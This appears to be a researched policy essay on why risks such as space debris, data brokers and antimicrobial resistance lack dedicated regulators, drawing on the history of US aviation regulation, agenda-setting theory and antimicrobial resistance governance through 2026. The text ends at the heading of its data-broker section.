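# Why some technology risks never acquire a dedicated regulator

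## What a dedicated regulator is and how one usually arises

Governments control many of the dangers of technology through specialised agencies, such as those that certify aircraft or license nuclear reactors. Other dangers have no such agency, although scientists and officials have known about them for decades. Examples include space debris, the dead satellites and fragments that circle the Earth at high speed, and antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve until drugs no longer kill them. No agency's main job is to deal with failures of trading algorithms, the programs that place orders on financial markets without a person approving each one. No US federal agency exists chiefly to control data brokers, the firms that collect and sell personal information. Researchers have tried to explain why these agencies are missing by studying how public attention shifts and how organised interests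 lobby. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, where a system may act on aims, or by means, that its developers and users did not intend (an alignment failure).

### Regulators, gaps and closure

A regulator is a public body with legal power to make or enforce rules. A dedicated regulator's main task is to control one risk or one industry's risks. Carrigan and Poole (2015) note in *Structuring Regulators*, a review of research on how governments design agencies, that legislators may build a regulator around a problem, an industry or a task. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with a problem, hazardous consumer products, while Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority oversaw an industry, offshore oil and gas. Either kind can be a dedicated regulator. The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department is organised around a task, litigation, and fits the term less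 well because its cases range over many industries.

Some agencies are hard to classify because they regulate a risk alongside other duties. The US Bureau of Land Management leases federal land to oil and gas companies and also regulates their production there, so controlling risk competes with its leasing work. Carrigan and Poole report that staff with several competing goals lose focus and motivation. But a combined agency can share information more easily and avoid disputes over jurisdiction, so a dedicated regulator is not necessarily better. Independence is a separate matter of how far elected officials can steer an agency, for example by dismissing its head or cutting its budget, and a dedicated regulator may sit inside an ordinary government department.

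A regulatory gap exists when no public body has both the duty and the power to act on the whole of a recognised risk. An agency needs both, because without the duty it may spend its staff on other things, and without the power it can do little beyond publishing warnings. Closure means creating a dedicated regulator or clearly assigning the whole risk to one existing body, and non-closure means that neither has happened.

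Several arrangements fall between no control and a dedicated agency, forming a rough scale of coverage. At the bottom there are no rules. Before 1926, American pilots needed no federal licence, and fatal accidents were routine, according to the *Brief History* published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's US aviation regulator. The next step up is voluntary guidance, which firms write or accept for themselves. In 1997, companies that sold "look-up" services for finding and identifying people formed an industry group and agreed on a code. Members promised to keep Social Security numbers from the general public and to undergo a yearly outside review. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, praised the code in *Individual Reference Services* (1997), a report to Congress. The industry later shut the group down.

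On the next step, an incumbent regulator, an existing agency whose governing law had some other purpose, covers part of the risk. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets the FTC act against a data broker whose files are used in decisions about credit, jobs or insurance. Brokers that sell data for marketing, or to locate people, fall outside that Act, as the FTC told the Senate in *What Information Do Data Brokers Have On Consumers* (2013). The step above that is a lead agency, which coordinates other agencies while they keep their own powers. In 1984 President Reagan gave the Department of Transportation that role for private rocket launches, though launch companies still had to get radio frequencies from the Federal Communications Commission. The top step is a dedicated agency, such as the Federal Aviation Agency that Congress created in 1958.

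Risks do not move through these steps in order, and some move back. A risk's position on the scale also does not determine whether the regulatory gap is closed. An existing regulator closes the gap if a legislature clearly makes it responsible for the whole risk, but a lead agency that only coordinates leaves it open.

### How American aviation got its agency

Aviation leaders believed that the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action, and at their urging Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which President Coolidge signed on May 20, 1926. The Act instructed the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, lay out airways and investigate accidents. The secretary, Herbert Hoover, wanted existing parts of his department to do the work, and only two of the five units of the new Aeronautics Branch were structurally part of it (FAA, 2012). The airways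 unit was in the Bureau of Lighthouses, and the research unit was in the Bureau of Standards. The first regulations appeared on December 31, 1926, and included a $500 fine for failing to apply for a licence.

Crashes then led the government to reorganize aviation regulation. One in 1931 killed the football coach Knute Rockne, and another in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting. In 1938 Congress moved civil aviation to an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority, which President Roosevelt split in two in 1940. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, back in the Commerce Department, ran air traffic control and enforced safety rules, while the Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the rules, investigated accidents and regulated fares. The Army, the Navy and later the Air Force flew under their own command. A committee tried to coordinate them all. Elwood Quesada, later the first head of the Federal Aviation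 Agency, called it "the most unsuccessful, abortive conglomerate of conflicting interest you would possibly imagine", according to the Eno Center for Transportation's history *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*.

By the early 1950s American aviation had plenty of regulation, but nobody controlled the whole of the airspace. Air traffic had more than doubled since the war, and there were 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955, according to the agency's historical chronology, FAA (2022). The government began planning a remedy before the famous accident. An advisory group recommended a large study in December 1955, and in February 1956 President Eisenhower appointed a retired general, Edward Curtis, to lead it.

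The visible harm came on June 30, 1956, when a Trans World Airlines airliner and a United airliner collided above the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both crews were flying under visual flight rules, which made pilots responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. Investigators found that better air traffic control would almost certainly have prevented the collision.

*Midair spurred modern ATC*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, credits the crash with persuading Congress to reverse a run of budget cuts. Funds for airway facilities rose from $16 million in fiscal 1956 to $75 million in fiscal 1957. Part of that rise may reflect plans already under way, since fiscal 1957 began the day after the collision. The increases of the next two years, which took the Civil Aeronautics Administration's budget from $278.4 million to $565 million, are easier to attribute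 to alarm about air traffic.

In April 1957, Curtis proposed a temporary Airways Modernization Board to develop a traffic control system for civil and military aircraft, and the Cabinet approved it within two days. In his final report in May, he warned of "a crisis in the making" and recommended an independent Federal Aviation Agency. He pointed out that the existing traffic control system was essentially two decades old, from a time when the standard airliner cruised at about 160 miles per hour. Eisenhower signed the law creating the temporary board in August. Congress set the board to expire on June 30, 1960, and requested a plan for a permanent agency by January 1959.

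The coalition behind the design included the firms that the agency would regulate. In November 1957 the directors of the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, passed a resolution in favour of an independent federal agency. Cost may have been one reason they were comfortable with the idea. Eisenhower repeatedly asked Congress to raise aviation fuel taxes to cover part of the cost of the airways, but Congress did not act until 1970, so general taxpayers paid much of the expense for the agency's first decade. Mike Monroney of Oklahoma, chairman of the aviation subcommittee, championed the proposal in the Senate. Time's *The Bird Watcher* describes him seizing on the Curtis report while it made "casual rounds" of some seventy committees and agencies.

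Meanwhile, the existing bodies did what they could with inadequate powers. In December 1957 the Civil Aeronautics Administration declared all airspace above 24,000 feet a control area, but it could guarantee separation only between aircraft that had filed instrument flight plans. In clear weather, a military jet could still cross an airliner's path without a controller's permission.

On April 21, 1958, an Air Force fighter struck a United airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. On May 20, a military trainer and a Capital Airlines plane collided over Maryland, killing 12. Monroney introduced his bill the next day, and within another day 33 senators had cosponsored it. Officials from Commerce and Defense, the two departments that stood to lose jurisdiction, spoke in favor of the plan in Cabinet. Both chambers passed the bill by voice vote, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act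 on August 23.

The Act gave the new agency legal power that all the earlier arrangements had lacked. The agency's head controlled the use of the navigable airspace and regulated "both civil and military operations" in it for safety and efficiency. The agency also took over most of the Civil Aeronautics Board's safety rulemaking, though the board kept accident investigation and economic regulation. It began operating on December 31, 1958, and by January 1961, according to an FAA history, it had 40,000 employees. Putting an agency in charge of the risk did not remove it. In December 1960 two airliners collided over Brooklyn, New York, and 136 people died, eight of them on the ground.

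According to *Air Law*, a law review comment on the Act, the crashes woke Congress to the need for immediate action. The Eno Center's account suggests a narrower role. Eisenhower and Quesada had meant to send a bill to Congress in January 1959, and the collisions of 1958 forced them to move some months early. The design, the airlines' support and the deadline were already in place. The 1956 collision probably mattered more, because it came before the funding and the temporary board, but Curtis was already at work by then. The crashes seem to have sped up a plan that people had already prepared.

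Where nobody has prepared one, a disaster may produce much less. *Policy Shock*, a study by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues of responses to major crises in industrialised democracies, found that governments sometimes reorganise their institutions and sometimes take cosmetic measures that mask inaction. Its introduction describes the usual sequence as an investigation of the causes followed by debate over what rules to change, "if any".

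### Measuring the wait

The United States put civil and military flight under one authority in 1958, 32 years after the first federal aviation rules. An observer in 1955 could have concluded that this would never happen. Likewise, when a risk has no regulator today, "never" can only mean "not yet", and we know only how long it has gone without one so far. Statisticians call such an observation censored because the record stops while the wait is still going on.

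The useful measure is therefore the time since people recognised the risk. For the four main cases the clock starts as follows.

| Risk | Starting point | Years by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobial resistance | 1945: Alexander Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, warned that doses too small to kill microbes could make them resistant | 81 |
| Space debris | 1978: Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, of the US space agency NASA, calculated that collisions in orbit would create fragments and so cause more collisions | 48 |
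| Data brokers | October 1996: three US senators asked the FTC to study databases that sell personal information | 30 |
| Trading algorithm failures | May 6, 2010: in the "Flash Crash", US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour | 16 |

These dates involve some judgement, most of all for data brokers. Federal attention to the trade in personal data goes back at least to 1970, the year of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That July the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service held hearings, published as *Mailing Lists* (1970), on bills to stop government agencies from handing out lists of names and addresses. A 1974 Senate bill, described in *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, would have set up a permanent Privacy Protection Commission with subpoena power. Congress instead created the temporary Privacy Protection Study Commission, which was to close 30 days after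 its final report, due in June 1977, according to documents at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. That report, *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977), has a chapter on mailing lists. But the 1970 Act dealt with credit and similar decisions, and the House bills and the proposed commission were chiefly about government records. The senators' request of 1996 is the better starting point because it led to the first FTC study of brokers outside the credit law. Starting from 1970 would add 26 years.

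A long wait for a dedicated regulator does not prove that one should exist, since a legislature may have considered the risk and reasonably decided that existing bodies could manage it. Such decisions are hard to study. Cary Coglianese and Daniel Walters, in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Agenda-Setting*, observe that keeping a matter off the agenda can be as important as putting it on, and that explaining why some problems reach an agency also requires explaining why others do not.

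A risk can have a dedicated regulator in one country and none in another, so a claim that it has no regulator needs to specify the place. Every member state of the European Union has an independent data protection authority whose main task is to enforce the law on personal data, which covers data brokers. In the United States, the FTC studied nine data brokers and then asked Congress to require more openness from the industry (FTC, 2014). No US federal agency has data brokers as its main task.

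### Eight conditions that keep a gap open

The working list below is meant for the cases discussed here and is not a standard classification. Several conditions may apply to the same risk.

1. No focusing event: the harm builds up without a single sudden, visible event large enough to force a decision.
2. Untraceable harm: nobody can tie the victims to a particular responsible party.
3. Lopsided stakes: those who would pay for regulation are few and organised, those who would gain are many and unorganised, and the government may itself be a customer of the industry.
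4. Split jurisdiction: several authorities each hold a part of the risk and none holds the whole.
5. Absorption: an incumbent regulator handles enough of the risk to remove the demand for a new one.
6. Voluntary substitute: industry codes, accords or private audits take the place of law.
7. Cross-border dependence: one country's rules cannot remove the risk and may cost its own firms.
8. High hurdles: a new law must pass many veto points, the stages at which someone can block it, or a rule needs proof and measurements that do not yet exist.

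## Antimicrobial resistance and the problem of political attention

Antimicrobial resistance is the oldest risk in the table above and causes the most deaths. Two of the eight conditions, no focusing event and untraceable harm, stand out in its history. Officials find it easier to act when the public can see a disaster happen and say who caused it, and with resistance the public can rarely do either. Political scientists have asked since the 1960s why governments take up some problems and not others that are similarly serious. Some study how problems get attention, and others study how people keep them from getting it.

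### How a problem reaches decision-makers

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. First, experts know about a problem but the public does not. Second, one or more dramatic events alarm people and make them enthusiastic about solving it quickly. Third, they learn what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the harm. Fourth, they grow discouraged or bored, and interest declines. Finally, the problem receives little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest. Downs expected this cycle for problems that most people did not suffer from, whose causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and that were not exciting in themselves.

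Agencies founded during the alarm usually outlive it, so a short burst of attention can have a lasting effect. But Downs argued from examples, chiefly the environmental movement, and measured nothing systematically. His cycle describes what happens once alarm begins, but it does little to predict which problems will cause alarm.

John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews, conducted over four years in the late 1970s, with congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and others who worked on health and transport in Washington. He concluded that three largely independent streams affect when government acts on an issue. In the problem stream, statistics, crises and complaints about existing programmes draw officials' attention to conditions. In the policy stream, specialists circulate proposals and discard those that look unworkable, unaffordable or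 unacceptable. The political stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A proposal has its best chance during a short "policy window", when the three streams come together. Someone usually has to join them, and Kingdon called that person a policy entrepreneur.

American aviation in 1958 fits this account well. Senator Monroney was the entrepreneur who joined a finished design to the alarm over that spring's collisions. But the account explains past laws better than it predicts new ones, because an analyst can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment after a law passes, while nobody has a reliable test in advance for whether a window is open.

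In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed issues over decades by counting magazine articles, coding their tone, and comparing them with the number and subject of congressional hearings. A small circle of officials, legislators and firms controlled civilian nuclear power policy for about two decades after the Second World War, while most people associated the technology with cheap energy and progress. Then scientists raised doubts about safety and press coverage turned critical. Other congressional committees, the courts and state regulators took up the subject, and the old circle lost control within a few years. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, meaning long stability broken by sudden change.

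Their later work on federal budgets found the same pattern, with far more tiny changes and far more very large ones than a bell curve would produce. This is good evidence about how policy changes in general. It would have given an observer in 1955 reason to expect that airspace rules might change abruptly, but no way to predict the year or to know whether any particular problem would be addressed.

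In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland used news coverage and congressional testimony to compare the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, causes harm or signals worse harm to come, is concentrated on a place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers almost simultaneously. Severe events generally drew more attention, but what followed depended on which groups were organised to use that attention. Seismologists and engineers pressed for research and preparation after earthquakes. Hurricanes had no comparable professional lobby, and the hearings after them focused on relief. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989 broke a deadlock of more than a decade over oil spill liability, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Supporters and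 opponents of nuclear power were already entrenched when the Three Mile Island reactor accident happened in 1979, and they fought over what it meant.

A disaster can meet every part of Birkland's definition and still change little. The definition also excludes harm that accumulates gradually, so his comparison cannot show how slow problems reach the agenda, as smoking and air pollution eventually did.

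### How issues stay off the agenda

These accounts mostly begin with issues that did get attention. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that scholars of city politics, who measured power by who won disputes, missed the disputes that never started. People also exercise power, they argued, by confining politics to questions that are safe for them. Bachrach and Baratz called the result a non-decision. In *Power and Poverty* (1970), based on research in Baltimore, they described several ways to produce one. The powerful may threaten a challenger or buy one off, appeal to an established rule or value, or send a demand into committees and procedures where it dies. Critics replied that researchers cannot observe non-decisions and could imagine any number of them.

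Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) studies political neglect by comparing Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed an ordinance controlling air pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed the difference to U.S. Steel's dominance in Gary, whereas several firms shared East Chicago. U.S. Steel said almost nothing about controls, but local leaders expected it to object and held back. Gary's strong party organisation also left the subject alone because it had little to gain from it.

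Crenson also analysed interviews from 51 American cities and found that air pollution became an issue less often where local leaders thought industry was powerful. His study is one of the few to explain inaction by comparing cities. But a reputation for power is not the same as power, and people in Gary, who depended more on a single employer, may have valued jobs above clean air.

The people who keep a cause off the agenda may be its natural champions. Charli Carpenter, who studies international advocacy, asked in a 2007 article in *International Organization* why groups that protect children in war zones had taken up the cause of child soldiers but not that of children born of wartime rape. For her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014), she followed three campaigns, for compensation to civilians harmed in lawful military operations, against infant male circumcision and against autonomous weapons.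 She and her colleagues also ran focus groups with practitioners. In judging particular causes, the practitioners discussed features of the cause itself, such as whether it had sympathetic victims and a clear culprit. They talked as much about relations among organisations, including who already owned the topic, whose work it might disrupt, and whether a leading group had endorsed it. A central organisation's refusal could stall a cause because smaller groups followed its lead.

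Organisations can quickly reverse such refusals. Autonomous weapons had little support among the large organisations in the late 2000s, yet in 2013 Human Rights Watch, one of the largest, helped to launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Carpenter could explain the change by activists' new links to the centre of the network, but hardly anyone could have predicted it.

Something similar may happen inside government. In the preliminary essay *Heuristic Agenda Closure in Administrative Government* (2025), Daniel Carpenter argues that legislatures hear from many kinds of people, while agencies specialise by topic and get a disproportionate share of their comments and meetings from the industries they regulate. An agency may therefore overlook solutions outside its field, even when its officials want much the same results as the legislators who set it up. Carpenter concedes that he picked examples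 of possible failure, so the idea still needs testing. If he is right, any specialised agency would struggle to see the whole of a problem like antimicrobial resistance, which runs through medicine, farming and sanitation.

Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard call a problem of this sort a "creeping crisis" in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2020). Their edited volume *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (2021) treats antimicrobial resistance as one example. Such a crisis threatens widely shared values or life-sustaining systems and develops over time and across space. Smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities respond only in part. Officials know about the threat, but each year looks much like the one before, and there is no moment at which someone must declare an emergency. The British government similarly classes resistance as a "chronic risk", according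 to *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The idea of a creeping crisis describes such problems well, but it does not predict when one will turn acute or whether officials will deal with it quietly first.

### How resistance arises and why nobody can trace a death

Microbes multiply fast and copy their genes imperfectly, so a few in a large population may carry a mutation that lets them survive a drug, for example by pumping it out, breaking it down or altering the part of the cell it attacks. The drug kills the others and the survivors multiply. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, even between species, often on small loops of DNA called plasmids, so a harmless gut bacterium may pass resistance to a dangerous one. Even correct use of an antibiotic favours resistant strains, and unnecessary use does so without benefiting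 anyone. Poor sanitation and crowded hospitals help resistant strains to spread.

In a 1976 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Stuart Levy and colleagues recorded the spread of antibiotic resistance on a Massachusetts farm. They gave chickens feed containing the antibiotic tetracycline, and within a week nearly all the bacteria in the chickens' guts were resistant to it. Within five to six months, more than 80% of the bacteria were resistant in 31% of the weekly samples from people living on the farm, compared with 7% of the samples from their neighbours. Levy's team could link the feed to resistance in people because they controlled the feed and sampled both households and birds from the beginning.

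Outside an experiment, nobody has records that trace a resistant infection to the antibiotic use behind it. A patient may carry a resistant strain for months before it causes an infection. The strain may owe its resistance to antibiotics that thousands of doctors prescribed, pharmacists sold without a prescription, or farmers mixed into feed, in several countries and over many years. Genetic sequencing can show that two patients in a hospital share a strain, which helps the hospital trace an outbreak, but it cannot show whose prescriptions produced the strain. Each contribution is also tiny, and many are blameless, such as a doctor's decision to treat pneumonia with an antibiotic. Victims therefore have no one to sue, and inspectors have no single breach to punish.

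The deaths are also hard to see because of how they are recorded. On a death certificate, doctors record the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to death. Suppose that a man with leukaemia has chemotherapy, catches a bloodstream infection that no available antibiotic can cure, and dies. His doctor will probably give leukaemia as the underlying cause and list sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to infection, as a later step in the chain. Resistance is a property of the microbe, not a disease, and the international coding system treats it as supplementary information. Doctors often omit it, and the man's relatives may never hear that resistance was involved.

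Few survivors think of themselves as victims of antimicrobial resistance, which helps to explain why patients have not formed a movement as people with HIV did in the 1980s. The phrase also puts people off. *Reframing Resistance* (2019), a report by the British research foundation Wellcome, found that the public understood the term poorly and advised campaigners to talk about routine treatments that would stop working. WHO, the UN's health agency, set up a task force of survivors in 2023, which suggests that little patient organising had developed without official help.

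A single death occasionally attracts notice. In 2016 a woman in her seventies died in Reno, Nevada, of an infection that resisted all 26 antibiotics tested against it. She had probably acquired the strain in India, where she had been in hospital several times. The case made headlines in January 2017, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a report on it, but no new federal regulator followed. The case was rare and alarming, which met part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but one death with no local culprit gave legislators little to act on.

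Food poisoning is a useful comparison because it also involves bacteria from farm animals. In January 1993, a dangerous strain of *E. coli* sickened more than 700 people in the western United States and killed four children. Health officials soon traced it to undercooked hamburgers from one restaurant chain, Jack in the Box. In 1994, the Agriculture Department's inspection service made it illegal to sell ground beef containing the strain, and it later issued new safety rules for meat and poultry plants. Cuéllar (2014) recounts in *Modeling Partial Agency Autonomy in Public-Health Policymaking* that the service imposed these rules over industry opposition with the help of allies among political appointees. Everyone could name the victims, the product and the company, even though the outbreak was far smaller than the annual toll of antimicrobial resistance.

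### Counting the deaths

Because death certificates are such a poor guide, researchers estimate the toll with statistical models. In *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), Christopher Murray and colleagues combined 471 million records from hospitals, laboratories and other sources to cover 204 countries and territories. They estimated that about 1.27 million deaths in 2019 were "attributable" to resistance, meaning that the person would have lived if the same infection had been treatable with the usual drugs. About 4.95 million deaths were "associated" with resistance, meaning that a resistant infection played some part. The larger figure includes many people who would have died even of a treatable infection. The estimate of attributable deaths ranges from 0.9 to 1.7 million, partly because many poor countries have few laboratories.

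On the lower count, about 3,500 people died each day, or 27 times the number who died in the Grand Canyon collision of 1956.

A second study from the same research programme, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024), also in *The Lancet*, estimated 1.14 million attributable and 4.71 million associated deaths in 2021. It forecast that, if current trends in health care and resistance continue, these would rise to 1.91 million and 8.22 million a year by 2050, and 39 million people would die from resistance between 2025 and 2050. Since 1990, deaths from resistance have fallen by more than half among children under five, largely because fewer of them catch severe infections, but have risen by more than 80% among people over 70.

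More recent evidence does not suggest that the trend has reversed. WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* found that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics. Fletcher (2026), in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting*, cites two studies from the summer of 2026. One, of more than 100,000 people, found steeply increased resistance among children with common infections in poorer settings. The other found persistent overuse of antibiotics in 72% of countries and territories with data.

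### Farm limits from the Swann report onwards

Governments have regulated one part of the problem, antibiotics for livestock, for over fifty years. Farmers discovered around 1950 that small, regular doses in feed made healthy animals grow faster. In the 1960s British bacteriologists found resistant salmonella spreading from calves to people, and the British government appointed a committee under Michael Swann, a zoologist. Its 1969 report recommended that farmers stop using drugs important in human medicine, such as penicillin and tetracycline, to promote growth, and that they be able to get these drugs only with a veterinary prescription.

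The Swann committee also proposed a single committee with overall responsibility for antibiotics in people, animals and food, though this body would have been an adviser rather than a regulator. Ministers restricted antibiotic growth promoters but set up only a weaker joint subcommittee, which they abolished at the start of the 1980s. Farms meanwhile continued to get the same drugs on veterinary prescription.

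In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for people and animals, tried to follow Britain by proposing to withdraw approval for penicillin and most tetracycline in feed for healthy animals. Congressional committees asked it to wait for more research. The National Academy of Sciences reported in 1980 that the available data had neither proved nor disproved a danger to human health. The FDA never held the hearings that the law required before a withdrawal, and in 2011 it formally dropped the proposals. Environmental groups sued, but in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA did not have to proceed.

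This episode supports Bachrach and Baratz in one respect, since the request for further study kept the issue from being decided. It differs from Gary, where the company kept quiet, because the drug and livestock industries lobbied openly. The demand for proof also shows how untraceable harm strengthens opponents, who did not have to show that the practice was safe as long as nobody could trace a patient's infection to animal feed.

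The FDA succeeded in banning a farm use of antibiotics when it could link that use to resistant infections in people. In 2000 it proposed a ban on fluoroquinolones, a class of antibiotics, in poultry. Its staff estimated how many Americans had caught resistant *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, from chicken. Bayer, the manufacturer, contested the proposal, and the ban took effect in 2005.

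In December 2013 the FDA asked manufacturers to voluntarily remove growth promotion from the labels of the remaining antibiotics important to human medicine and to put their other uses under veterinary supervision. All the companies agreed, and the change took effect in January 2017. Sales of these drugs for livestock fell by a third that year, then rose by 9% in 2018. Farmers may still give them to healthy animals to prevent disease if a veterinarian approves.

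European governments acted sooner, and did so through legislation. Sweden banned antibiotic growth promoters in 1986, and the European Union banned the last of them from January 2006. Since January 2022, EU law has also forbidden routine use of antibiotics in farm animals and allowed preventive treatment only in exceptional cases. Sales of veterinary antibiotics in 25 European countries fell by 53% between 2011 and 2022, according to the European Medicines Agency. There is evidence from Denmark that resistance can fall too. After the country stopped using the growth promoter avoparcin in 1995, Frank Aarestrup and colleagues (2001) found that the share of samples of one chicken gut bacterium that were resistant to related drugs dropped from 73% to 6% in five years.

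None of these measures had to wait for a mass disaster. Scientists, veterinary officials and, in Sweden, the farmers themselves prepared them, and legislatures adopted them with modest public attention. A theory that treats focusing events as necessary would not explain these measures. But they cover only animals, and mainly feed.

### Who holds power over the rest

No American agency has both the duty and the power to control antimicrobial resistance as a whole. The FDA approves drugs but does not regulate how doctors practise, and state boards license doctors. The CDC counts infections and issues advice. Cuéllar uses the CDC to show that an agency can influence health through surveillance and reputation, but these do not let the CDC order a clinic to stop prescribing. The Agriculture Department inspects meat, and the Environmental Protection Agency decides whether growers may spray antibiotics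 on crops. Since 2020, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has required participating hospitals to run programmes for careful antibiotic use. A task force under the secretaries of health, agriculture and defence has coordinated the departments since 2014 but has not changed their powers.

Britain has put more effort into coordination, with mixed results. The Public Accounts Committee found that the government had spent over £560 million on its antimicrobial resistance programme between 2020–21 and 2023–24, while resistance contributed to an estimated 35,200 deaths a year. Antibiotic use in animals fell, but there was very little progress on resistant infections in people. The government's targets for 2024–29 are less ambitious than the previous ones.

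Four organisations share the work internationally: WHO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), its Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH). WHO and FAO help set food standards, and WOAH sets standards for animal health, but none of the four can inspect a farm or fine a country for overusing antibiotics. Their members adopted a global action plan in 2015 and promised to write national ones. By November 2026 all 47 countries in WHO's African region had written theirs, according to allAfrica's *WHO Seeks Urgent Implementation of Action Plans Across 47 African Countries* (2026), but WHO's regional director complained that implementation was uneven and called for funding and clear responsibilities.

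World leaders have taken up antimicrobial resistance twice at the UN General Assembly, in 2016 and in September 2024. At the second meeting they pledged to cut the 4.95 million annual deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030. They also set goals of raising $100 million in start-up funding and having funded national plans in at least 60% of countries. An early draft of the declaration included a target of cutting antimicrobial use in farming by at least 30%, but negotiators removed the number and left in a promise to reduce use "meaningfully". The declaration is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

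### The evidence panel and the money in 2026

The same declaration invited the four organisations to set up an Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance in 2025. An inter-agency group had recommended such a panel in 2019, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*. The secretariat says the panel is needed because data on resistance are scattered across sectors, which weakens the case for funding and prevents policymakers from comparing solutions.

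The draft design of November 2025 gave the panel thirty independent experts, with governments as observers and a secretariat at UNEP. In its brief *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, welcomed the panel but worried about its independence, because the four organisations would run the secretariat, pick the first experts and sit on the expert committee. The South Centre also warned that poorer countries might be unable to pay for observers, and advised the panel to start small until it had secure funding.

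WHO, FAO and their partner organisations had planned to launch the independent scientific panel on antimicrobial resistance on 10 December 2025, at the UN Environment Assembly. Instead, they held an event that day "to advance discussions" on setting it up, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Science to inform Transformative Policies*. Consultation with governments continued into 2026. By November the secretariat had drawn up terms of reference and a conflict-of-interest policy, but the Global Strategy Lab's *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026) still gave the founding date as later that year. The organisations launched the panel in December 2026, a year late and seven years after it was recommended (Adebowale-Tambe, 2026, *WHO, FAO, others launch independent scientific panel to tackle antimicrobial resistance*).

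The panel will not regulate anything. In GARDP's *Why the IPEA matters now*, several research and advocacy organisations that support it ask that it only assess evidence and not set standards, partly to avoid overlap with the UN agencies. They also point out that the UN's "invitation" did not settle what legal authority the four organisations had to create the panel.

Money is scarcer than political attention. Fletcher reports that only about 10% of national action plans have adequate funding, citing a draft agreement that Nigeria prepared as host of a ministerial conference in Abuja on 6–8 December 2026. The UN bodies leading the work face budget cuts, and in July 2025 the British government decided to end the Fleming Fund, which had paid for laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries. The draft Abuja Compact asks governments to fund work on resistance from their ordinary budgets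 and to report more data to international organisations.

Antimicrobial resistance has had two policy windows, in Kingdon's sense, at the highest political level. Both had statistics, willing heads of government and organised experts, who had proposals ready for targets, national plans and an evidence panel. A shortage of attention therefore explains the lack of public pressure behind the resulting promises fairly well, but explains their content less well.

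### The objection that a regulator would not help

Many specialists would say the missing regulator is a side issue, because people die for lack of drugs and care. GARDP, a non-profit that develops antibiotics, argues in *AMR is BIG. Our response is BIGGER* (2026) that the world needs new ones now. Companies have little reason to make them, because doctors hold good new antibiotics in reserve, which keeps sales low. The American firm Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. WHO counted 90 antibacterial treatments in clinical development in 2025, down from 97 two years earlier, and judged only 15 of them innovative.

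Existing drugs also fail to reach many patients. GARDP researchers estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* (2025) that only about 7% of people with certain highly resistant infections in eight low- and middle-income countries received a suitable antibiotic in 2019. In the 2024 *Lancet* forecast, a scenario with better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics has 92 million fewer deaths between 2025 and 2050. A regulator cannot build clinics or sewers, and it would not have removed several of the obstacles that the Public Accounts Committee listed in Britain, including run-down hospital buildings and workforce gaps.

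New drugs lose their effectiveness too. Methicillin went on sale in Britain in 1959 to treat infections that resisted penicillin, and scientists reported the first resistant strains in 1961. Without controls on use, each new antibiotic stays effective for less time than it should, and results from Denmark and elsewhere in Europe indicate that rules can change how much farmers use and how much resistance follows. A regulator could also control both supply and use, for instance by requiring a company to supply a reserve drug wherever patients need it while limiting its routine sale. England has done part of this by contract. Its health service pays firms a fixed subscription for certain antibiotics, so their income from those drugs does not depend on selling more.

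Both sides are partly right, and they disagree mostly about scale. An agency with power over antibiotics in medicine and farming would control one important cause of resistance, but sanitation, hospital care and drug development would still depend on public spending. This helps explain why campaigners have seldom made a dedicated regulator their main demand, and why even a strong one would struggle to take responsibility for the whole risk.

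## Data brokers and the balance of organised interests

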